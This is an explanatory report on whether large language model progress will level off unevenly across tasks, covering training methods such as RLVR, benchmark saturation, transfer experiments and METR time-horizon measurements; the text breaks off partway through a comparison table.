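# Whether AI Progress Will Level Off in Some Tasks and Not Others, and Whether Language Models Are One Approach Among Many

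## The two claims and the terms they need

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Further training turns it into a program that follows instructions and solves tasks. LLMs underlie coding assistants, most of the software "agents" that carry out long jobs on a computer, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their abilities have grown quickly but unevenly, and researchers disagree about what will happen next.

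Two predictions often appear together. One is that gains from LLMs will level off in some kinds of task while continuing in others (the uneven-plateau claim). The other is that different designs of AI will keep distinct strengths and weaknesses, with LLMs as one approach among many, instead of giving way to one general system (the many-approaches claim). They sound like a single sceptical outlook, but neither implies the other, and all four combinations are coherent:

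- LLMs plateau unevenly and still have no better rival. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes a colleague who manages a research centre's finances through several awkward university portals, some out-of-date guidance and a set of people she has to know to ask. LLMs could go on improving at mathematics, stall at work like this, and lose none of it to another kind of AI, because no other kind can do it either. A person would keep the job.
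- LLMs plateau unevenly and other designs do better where they stall. LLMs might stop improving at handling physical objects, for instance, while robots that learn from recorded and simulated movement carry on.
- LLMs improve at everything and displace the alternatives. Some people expect a "drop-in remote worker", a system able to do whatever a human remote worker does. If it also matched today's specialised programs in quality and cost, both claims would be false.
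- LLMs improve at everything and the alternatives survive anyway. LLMs could get better at chess every year, and a dedicated chess engine could remain stronger and far cheaper per move.

Each claim can also fail in a less obvious way. If progress stopped everywhere at once because money or chips ran short, the plateau would not be uneven. If a new design beat LLMs at every task, a single general system would still dominate, though it would not be an LLM. Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, compares the options to a tree of technologies. Researchers may get far along the present branch, may have to step back to a neighbouring one, or may have to go back a long way, perhaps past neural networks.

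Both claims also need a time period. Toner expects unevenness to continue and thinks this is compatible with AI surpassing people at most or all things in the long run. Someone who holds the uneven-plateau claim for the next ten years may not disagree with someone who denies it for the next hundred.

### How an LLM is made

Commercial developers publish little about their training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything, so its Olmo 3 is a convenient example, though it is small by commercial standards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for a version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

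Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The network reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.39 if p was 0.25, and 0.69 if p was 0.5. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty. Olmo 3 trained this way on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. A shorter "midtraining" stage followed, on 100 billion tokens with a larger share of mathematics, code and worked answers, and then a stage on long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days from the start of training to the finished model.

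Instruction training turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. Olmo 3 used about 2.25 million such examples, many with responses written by other LLMs. Developers then usually train the LLM on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the LLM learns to produce answers that the network scores highly. Ettinger and colleagues skipped the separate network and trained the LLM directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

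Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of the major stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as replacing the learned judge with a fixed, rule-based checker. The model attempts a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the known one or runs its code against tests. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the update makes the successful sequences of tokens more probable. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

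In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) dates the recipe of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and human feedback to roughly 2020–2022, and says that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) became a standard stage of training in 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, Karpathy adds that models trained with RLVR learn to break problems into intermediate steps and go back over their work, without anyone programming those strategies.

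The last ingredient is extra computation at the time of answering. A "thinking" model writes a long intermediate text before its final answer, and each token requires another pass through the network. Ettinger and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens in their tests and noted that some rival models would probably have done better with more. A test score therefore depends on both the model and how much computation it was allowed. The team also built a version of Olmo 3 that skips the intermediate text, for users who care more about speed.

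### One approach or two

An architecture is the structure of the network. Olmo 3, like nearly all current LLMs, is a transformer, in which each token draws information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. An approach is the combination of an architecture, a training objective and a source of data. A transformer that predicts text and a transformer that predicts the next movement of a robot arm share an architecture but are different approaches.

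The boundary is not sharp. RLVR trains a model by rewarding its own attempts instead of having it imitate people's writing, so on a strict reading it is a new approach. Toner puts it on the same branch as everything since the first GPT models, because developers added it to the existing line of models instead of starting again. In May 2025 she judged that the returns from scaling up pretraining alone were slowing somewhat, while researchers inside the companies thought they were at an early point with reasoning training. On the strict reading, one approach was flattening as another took over, while on the looser and more common reading, LLMs kept improving. In this report, an LLM trained with RLVR still counts as an LLM.

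The whole system is the model plus its interface and tools. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) separates the "model layer" from the "system layer" because a calculator or a search engine can change performance substantially. For example, an LLM might call a chess engine whenever a user asks for a move. The user sees one general product that plays superb chess, but it combines two approaches, and the chess strength comes from the engine, which searches through positions under exact rules.

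For the many-approaches claim, the engineer's count seems right because the claim concerns where abilities come from. Testing the LLM without the tool settles most cases. If the LLM plays chess much worse without the engine, the engine's design still has a strength that the LLM lacks. If the LLM plays just as well alone, and with as little computation, the engine is redundant. Someone deciding what software to buy may reasonably prefer the user's count, and people who argue about whether "LLMs will do everything" often haven't decided which count they mean.

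### Plateau and saturation

A capability has reached a plateau when its rate of improvement falls to near zero and stays there. Saturation, which looks the same on a graph of scores, occurs when scores on a test are so close to the maximum that the test no longer shows whether the capability is improving.

Suppose ability *a* rises in equal steps and the test score is the logistic function of ability, 1/(1 + e^−a), a standard assumption in the statistics of testing. Now suppose a harder test of the same ability has its midpoint at 4 instead of 0.

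| Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

Ability rose steadily, but the easier test gained 38 points and then 10, and a further step of 2 in ability would add less than 2 points. Those scores alone would suggest a slowdown. The harder test gained 10 points and then 38 over the same two steps, which alone would suggest a take-off. If ability had stopped at 2, the easier test would have stayed at 88% and the harder one at 12%. A flat score far below the maximum is much better evidence of a plateau than a flat score near the top.

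Olmo 3's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 95.6% to 96.2% between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of its longest RLVR run. Over the same period, its score on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics contest, rose from 66.2% to 78.1%. Judging by MATH alone, the model's mathematical ability would seem to have almost stopped improving.

The logistic correction removes only part of the difference. Converted back into ability, the scores rise by 0.15 on MATH and 0.60 on AIME. One possible reason is that the tests draw on somewhat different skills. Another is that the true maximum on MATH is below 100% because some of its official answers are wrong; Ettinger and colleagues note that tests can saturate near their rate of labelling errors. If the maximum were 97% (a figure chosen for illustration), the rise on MATH would be 0.57, nearly the same as on AIME. When scores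 are near the maximum, whether ability seems to have stalled can therefore depend on how many official answers are assumed to be wrong.

"Lasting" is also hard to apply, because nobody can tell during a slowdown whether it will last. Toner recalls headlines in 2022 about deep learning hitting a wall, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In late 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was struggling to get the results it wanted from larger pretrained models. On the same day OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model whose results impressed even a well-known sceptic. The trouble with pretraining may well have been real, but LLMs' capabilities had not plateaued.

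### From Moravec's paradox to the "jagged frontier"

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. As an example, Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but programs did not match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that evolution had a very long time to improve perception and movement, while abstract thought is recent and seems hard only because people are not yet good at it.

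In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the pattern on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither group interesting, and once they set both aside, the remaining tasks are almost by definition easy for one and hard for the other. He adds that computer vision was a favourite example of a hard problem for machines until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. This seems a strong argument against using the paradox to forecast which abilities will come next. It is less effective against Erdil's milder claim that difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to difficulty for machines.

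This unevenness is now called the "jagged technological frontier", a term from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with management consultants. The paper proposed that of two tasks that seem about equally hard to a person, one may be well within AI's ability and the other outside it. Tasks inside and outside the frontier can come up in the same afternoon's work. Unlike Moravec's contrast, in which reasoning was easy for machines and perception hard, the jagged frontier doesn't specify which kind of task is easier.

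Jaggedness is also relative to people. Morris and colleagues point out that humans are jagged too, since no one is equally good at everything, and that even the average over many people is uneven. They therefore call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and they propose a jaggedness index that measures departures from that pattern. The choice of humans matters because a model may look quite different when compared with average adults than when compared with experts in each task.

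AI's present jaggedness is weak evidence for the uneven-plateau claim, because it shows how strong each ability is now, not how fast it is improving. Toner lists several ways the frontier could move: the spikes could grow, the hollows could fill in, or the whole line could advance evenly. If it advanced evenly, AI would stay jagged without any ability reaching a plateau. The hollows could also fill in because the strongest abilities had stalled while the weaker ones caught up. AI would then become less jagged even though the uneven-plateau claim had come true.

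## Why gains may differ between tasks, and what training experiments show

Language models' uneven abilities today don't show which abilities will stop improving. Forecasting that requires a reason why training should work better on some tasks than on others.

### Proposed causes

Researchers most often point to the cost of checking an answer. RLVR needs a program that can mark each attempt, so developers can apply it directly only to tasks that have one. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns this into a general rule. The easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He has five conditions in mind:

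- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. By contrast, anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that diet is good for people would take years. Developers can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key for a contest problem or a thorough set of tests for a program in advance. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons.

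"Law" seems too strong a word. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and nearly all of those are easy to check. But he also says that people would be unlikely to adopt a benchmark without a quick and reliable check. Hard-to-check tasks are therefore mostly missing from his evidence, so we can't conclude from it that AI does worse on them. Narayanan found much the same flaw in Moravec's paradox. The word "solvable" also makes the rule hard to disprove, because a defender can always say that an unsolved problem wasn't solvable. The mechanism is plausible, but training experiments can test it better than the history of benchmarks can.

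Gains may also differ between tasks because some have more training data than others. Pretraining makes a model better at predicting the kinds of text in its training data. The web holds a great deal of worked mathematics and computer code, but hardly any record of what an experimental chemist does when a home-made part doesn't fit.

Toner also starts with how easily results can be checked, then adds three other reasons gains may differ. The first is whether people can write down the context a task requires. A user can paste a codebase into an LLM, but can't do the same with what Toner's colleague knows about university finance. The second is whether the AI faces adversaries. A scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed, while an agent on the open web encounters pages written to hijack it. The third is whether the task involves physical work. Laboratory robots can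 already mix and measure some new materials, but they are a long way from being able to work in her husband's chemistry laboratory, where a takeaway container is taped to the apparatus.

Not all of these factors would cause a plateau. An LLM might do the finance job well if somebody wrote down all the context it lacks. Adversaries raise the reliability a job demands, but the underlying skill may keep improving. Toner thinks the curve is probably rising for many of these tasks. Scarce data and expensive checking slow the learning itself, so they are more likely to cause a plateau.

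### Erdil's estimate from first principles

All of these causes assume that AI will keep learning roughly as it does now. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks forecasters rely too much on this assumption. He accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do a little, but for tasks it can't do at all, he would estimate the difficulty from the brain's resources, the available data and the cost of reward signals. He bases his case partly on past forecasts. An influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne tied automation to programmers' ability to write rules for every contingency, and deep learning soon removed that requirement. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation.

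Erdil estimates what would be enough to build a network for any cognitive task a brain can do. Running the network would take about 10^15 operations per second. Training it would take about 10^24 operations in total, since a person has lived roughly a billion (10^9) seconds by age 30. It would also need as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, so he concludes that they lack the algorithm.

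Evolution produced such an algorithm with fewer than 10^45 operations, an upper limit Erdil derives from thermodynamics. AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 by early 2025. He assumes each further factor of ten is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen factors of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this for doubts about the model, then says the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The even spread over factors of ten is a convenient assumption, and a different one would give a quite different number.

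His prediction about the order of tasks is more relevant to uneven plateaus. He expects AI to reach human level first where it has the largest advantage in data and where evolution has given people the least efficient algorithms. For this reason he expects science to be relatively exposed to automation, although an influential 2023 study of jobs treated scientific skill as making jobs less exposed to LLMs. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, doubts the evolutionary half of the argument. AI has made steady progress on recognising faces, producing language and working out what other people think, all of which mattered to our ancestors. Scientific reasoning may have helped them too. If so, the evolutionary age of a skill is a poor guide to when AI will acquire it, and the prediction has to rest mainly on data.

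### Training on one subject and testing on others

If LLMs improve faster at mathematics and code because answers there are easy to check, the consequences depend on whether those gains spread to other tasks. An LLM that learned from algebra to plan ahead and catch its own mistakes might also get better at organising events, and the lack of an automatic check for events would then matter much less.

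Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies of it on the same set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy by RLVR, using only the correct final answers as a guide, and another by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model. Each row below averages four tests, in per cent.

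| Tests | Before training | Fine-tuned on worked solutions | Trained with RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

RLVR on mathematics helped in all three groups, but fine-tuning on the same problems made models much worse at ordinary conversation. RLVR also ranked above fine-tuning in an audit of more than 20 published models.

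The gains spread less beyond mathematics than the averages suggest. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The fine-tuned copies improved just as much on that test, so the untrained model was probably failing to answer in the required form, which almost any training would have fixed. On the three remaining tests, the RLVR copy gained about 9.5 points on average, against 26 in mathematics. That is still a real effect. The RLVR copy's coding score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the fine-tuned copy's fell to 21.9%.

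Mathematics may also be an unusually good or bad subject to learn from. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 checkable problems from each of six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means working out what a program does without running it. They trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of an earlier Qwen model on each subject alone and on all six together. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but improved much at logic, simulation and tables only when the training included the subject being tested.

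Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen had seen plenty of mathematics, code and science during pretraining, so training on almost anything brought out abilities it already had. They did not have Alibaba's pretraining data, so this is still a guess, but it fits the view that data supply matters. On their zebra puzzles (work out who lives in which house from a list of clues), the 7-billion-parameter model they trained on their full collection scored 39.4, while two models of the same size that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6. Other differences between the teams' methods may account for some of that gap. Even so, the fact that a program can check a zebra puzzle instantly did not help models that had not practised on such puzzles.

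Harder training problems also had uneven effects. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on difficult mathematics problems, the score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on HumanEval, a basic coding test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

A 2026 paper makes the spread of gains look even less predictable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that after Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 received identical mathematics training, one model improved and the other got worse on many outside tests. Adding code to Qwen3's training helped with code but did not improve the model generally.

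Gains also differ between subjects where answers can be checked. In *LUMOS* (2026), RLVR clearly beat supervised fine-tuning in mathematics but not in code. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several candidate answers, and the gains were again larger in mathematics. One possible explanation in the paper is that software tests are noisy, since a faulty program can pass a short set of tests and a correct one can fail over formatting. That would support Wei's condition that checks should track quality closely. But the paper also notes that judging code takes a wider range of knowledge, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

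### Whether RLVR adds abilities or sharpens old ones

RLVR might only make an LLM more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, gains would flatten as reliability approached 100%, and further gains would have to come from pretraining or another method.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@256 comes closer to measuring reach. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on one attempt.

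Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RLVR-trained models did better on a first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The team found the same pattern in code and in mathematics problems with pictures.

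They also checked whether the untrained models were guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. For 24 of the 25 problems that the untrained model solved, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Sampling more varied answers from the trained models did not close the gap, and six versions of the training algorithm gave similar results. Distillation, or training on worked answers from a stronger model, raised success at every number of attempts, so a model of this size could evidently learn more than it had through RLVR.

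Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that pass@256 is biased against RLVR. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10^−15. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can lower the score on other problems by making the model's answers less varied. Most of the training in standard RLVR goes to problems of this kind.

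Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average first-attempt success on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved, so the overall score fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, making the wrong answers less likely, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests.

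This is good evidence that the losses Yue and colleagues found are avoidable, but weaker evidence of large new abilities. A refined version of the method matched the original model's pass@256 on one test (78.5%) and barely beat it on another (81.1% against 80.9%). The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, is three more problems out of 30. "Unsolvable" is also imprecise here, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail 256 in a row about 77% of the time.

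Commercial pretraining data is too large and too poorly documented for anyone to say what an LLM has already been trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models (100 million parameters) from scratch. They generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of operations, pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, and then applied reinforcement learning at various difficulties. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

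On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved first attempts and left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. The model learned little from problems far beyond its ability. Reinforcement learning also could not carry the skill over to a type of story that made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but 1% was enough.

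The simplest reading is that RLVR can extend an ability only if the model already shows it occasionally. Success at one level can then lead to occasional success at the next, so the limit on what RLVR can achieve can rise, though it may not keep rising. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes a similar view and calls RL's success "highly contingent".

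Experiments on combining skills mostly fit this reading. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on two mathematical skills separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model could learn chains of three to five sub-problems by reinforcement learning if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those examples, it made no progress, even though it already had the individual skills. This conflicts with an earlier study the paper cites, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

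Gains can be large with suitable examples. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models of four sizes on problems made by combining two others, and tested them on problems made by combining three. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RLVR. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5% after ordinary RLVR.

Better reliability can also look like a new ability to an observer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier" in tasks where every step must be right, because the chance of finishing is the product of the chances for each step. The table shows this for a 20-step task, treating each step as a single token. Its middle column gives the pretraining penalty, −log p.

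| Chance of getting one step right | Penalty on that step | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

Tests of the whole task would show a model going from hopeless to competent, while tests of the individual steps would show steady refinement. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the refinement view. It concludes that RLVR changed the models' final outputs without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. For forecasting what LLMs will be able to do, though, a rise from 1% to 82% on a task is a large change, whatever happened inside the network.

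### Smooth averages and irregular tasks

The same arithmetic applies to pretraining. A model's average penalty, or loss, tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computation, but its success on a long task can stay near zero through much of that fall and then climb quickly. A flat score near the bottom of a scale is therefore also ambiguous, because the model may be getting better at the individual steps.

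The average loss can also keep falling when one skill has stopped improving. Suppose that one token in ten thousand depends on some ability, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. This large improvement lowers the average by only 0.0002, so the curve would look the same if the ability had not improved at all. A smooth loss curve is therefore good evidence that pretraining is still working, but almost no evidence about any one task. Larger models also don't always score higher on a particular task. In *Composition-RL*, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% on the three-part problems after ordinary RLVR, compared with 70.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The two models may differ in more than size, however.

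### Rewards where no exact check exists

If checkability limits training, developers have a strong reason to make more answers checkable, and they can do this by using a second model as the judge. Cheng and colleagues used a small model to decide whether answers to open-ended science questions agreed with the reference answers. The science questions and their judge were noisier than the other material, so the team filtered the questions more strictly and kept 3,600 of 31,700, compared with 54,400 of 118,200 in mathematics.

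Grading with a written rubric is further from exact checking. An expert lists what a good answer should contain, and a judging model awards points for each item. For example, a medical reply might earn points for asking which other medicines the patient takes. This produces the graded reward that Wei recommends. But the LLM learns to satisfy the list and the judge. Anything the expert forgot to write down earns no points, and a fluent answer that only appears to meet an item may earn full marks.

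Developers can also turn ordinary text into questions with definite answers. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) did this with medical and cybersecurity text in English and several other languages. Models trained on multiple-choice questions made from the medical text often did better on medical tests than models given RLVR only on other data, so both the subject of the questions and the extra training mattered.

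These methods weaken the claim that LLMs must stall wherever no automatic check exists today, although they don't remove the underlying difficulty. A judge can mark an event plan against a rubric in seconds, but somebody still has to establish that plans with high marks lead to good events.

### Whether automated research would fill the gaps

Toner says a common reply to such arguments is that AI's weaknesses matter only until AI can automate AI research and do whatever research is needed to remove them. She does not dismiss this reply. How well it works probably depends on the cause of each weakness.

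If AI still needs a better learning algorithm, as Erdil thinks, automated researchers could work on finding one. They could also write checkers, clean data and turn text into questions. Much of this work can be scored with a test, so it meets Wei's conditions fairly well, and AI may become good at it early.

Automated research would help less with tasks where feedback arrives slowly from outside the computer. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even a thousand automated researchers would have to wait for the result or find a quicker measure and show that it predicts the result. They would also tend to improve first what they could measure most easily, which could widen the gaps between tasks for a while. Coey imagines an AI that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from the knowledge of 1904 and still lose to the best human at selling business software. Research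 would then be automated while other gaps remained. The claim that progress will level off in some tasks and not others could hold for a time and then fail, depending on how fast the automated researchers closed those gaps.

### Whether fast growth makes the weak areas irrelevant

The writer Tomas Pueyo gives a different reply in a widely shared picture, arguing that human ability is roughly fixed while AI's whole frontier is expanding fast. On his view, AI may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but that will hardly matter once it runs vending machines better than any person. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study of consultants that introduced the "jagged frontier", answers him in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing).

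Pueyo's view depends on the weak areas improving at a reasonable speed. An ability measured at a tenth of the human level would pass that level in a little over three years if it doubled every year, but would take 47 years if it grew by 5% a year. Mollick's main example of slow growth is memory. LLMs do not permanently learn from new tasks as an employee does, and a group of scientists who mapped AI's abilities found very little improvement in memory, while reading and mathematics improved rapidly.

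He also argues that a small weakness can block a whole job. In one study, GPT-4.1 helped researchers reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence) in two days, work that would normally take about twelve person-years. It was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases.

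Coey models this idea by treating a job's output as the product of the quality of each task. For example, suppose a person has quality 0.9 on each of three tasks, and an AI has 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5. The person's output is 0.73 and the AI's is 0.49, so the AI does worse overall despite being better at two of the three tasks. Output is highest, at 0.88, when the AI does those two tasks and the person does the third. This only works if somebody can divide the job easily, which Coey doubts for messy work.

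None of that requires a plateau. Mollick also expects weaknesses to disappear suddenly, because companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. For example, AI couldn't make good slide presentations until image generators could draw legible text. Once Google had such a generator, its software could produce whole decks as images. An ability that seems to have stopped improving may therefore lack only one component. Some of his other bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to recruit patients for a clinical trial, limit what AI achieves but not its abilities. His argument is a good answer to the idea that growth makes jaggedness harmless, but it gives less support to the claim that particular abilities will level off permanently.

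### The models and tasks behind the evidence

Both replies are about the most capable commercial systems, but most of the training experiments used open models with 100 million to 32 billion parameters, and size may change the results. On AIME, Cheng and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its untrained version after 64 attempts, while their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, the smaller model's success levelled off at about 32 attempts, while the larger model's kept rising. However, the result from Yue and colleagues on Minerva shows that a 32-billion-parameter model can also fall behind its untrained version.

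*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes closer to commercial practice. It trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six outside tests, four of which came out after the team had collected its training data. The largest gain represents only four more tasks, as the model went from completing 1 of 20 to 5 of 20 on SWE-Marathon, a test made up of software builds lasting several hours. The paper also reports that the training tasks and reward favoured every behaviour it identified in the trained model.

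These experiments are limited more by their narrow range of subjects than by the size of their models. Most use mathematics, code and puzzles, because these come with answers. None trained an LLM on business strategy or on managing a university's accounts. Such tasks don't come with answers, which makes it hard for researchers to run the experiment on them and for developers to train on them.

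## Rates of progress measured in different domains

If abilities are easier to train when answers are easy to check, measured progress should be fastest in subjects such as mathematics and code, and slow or absent elsewhere. Percentages on different tests can't settle this, as Olmo 3's scores on MATH and AIME showed. A comparison needs a common unit, and the best-known candidate is how long a task takes a person.

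### Estimating a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in early 2025. To estimate how long each task takes a person, its staff usually hire professionals, time them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt each task several times. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the results.

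For each model, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the team fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then perform as follows:

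| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes to do it, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, notes that the best model of early 2025 had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of less than a minute, though there is too little data at that level to trust the figure.

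Even within software, a model's average performance can hide large differences between tasks that take people the same amount of time. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. On the original tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks had changed. For the period since 2024, the new suite gave a doubling time of 89 days.

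### Nine benchmarks compared

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, using mostly scores published by others. Where scores were available for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks, the team estimated the horizon h and β together. Many leaderboards give only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For those, the team assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce the observed score.

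Suppose half the tasks on a test take a person 10 minutes, the other half take 40 minutes, and a model scores 50% overall. A horizon of 20 minutes would explain the score, because the model would then succeed on 65% of the short tasks and 35% of the long ones.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans were often rough. For one set of mathematics problems, a METR researcher timed himself. For a practice version of the AIME contest, he divided the three hours allowed among the questions according to their likely difficulty. Self-driving required a different method, based on the average time between failures.

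| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
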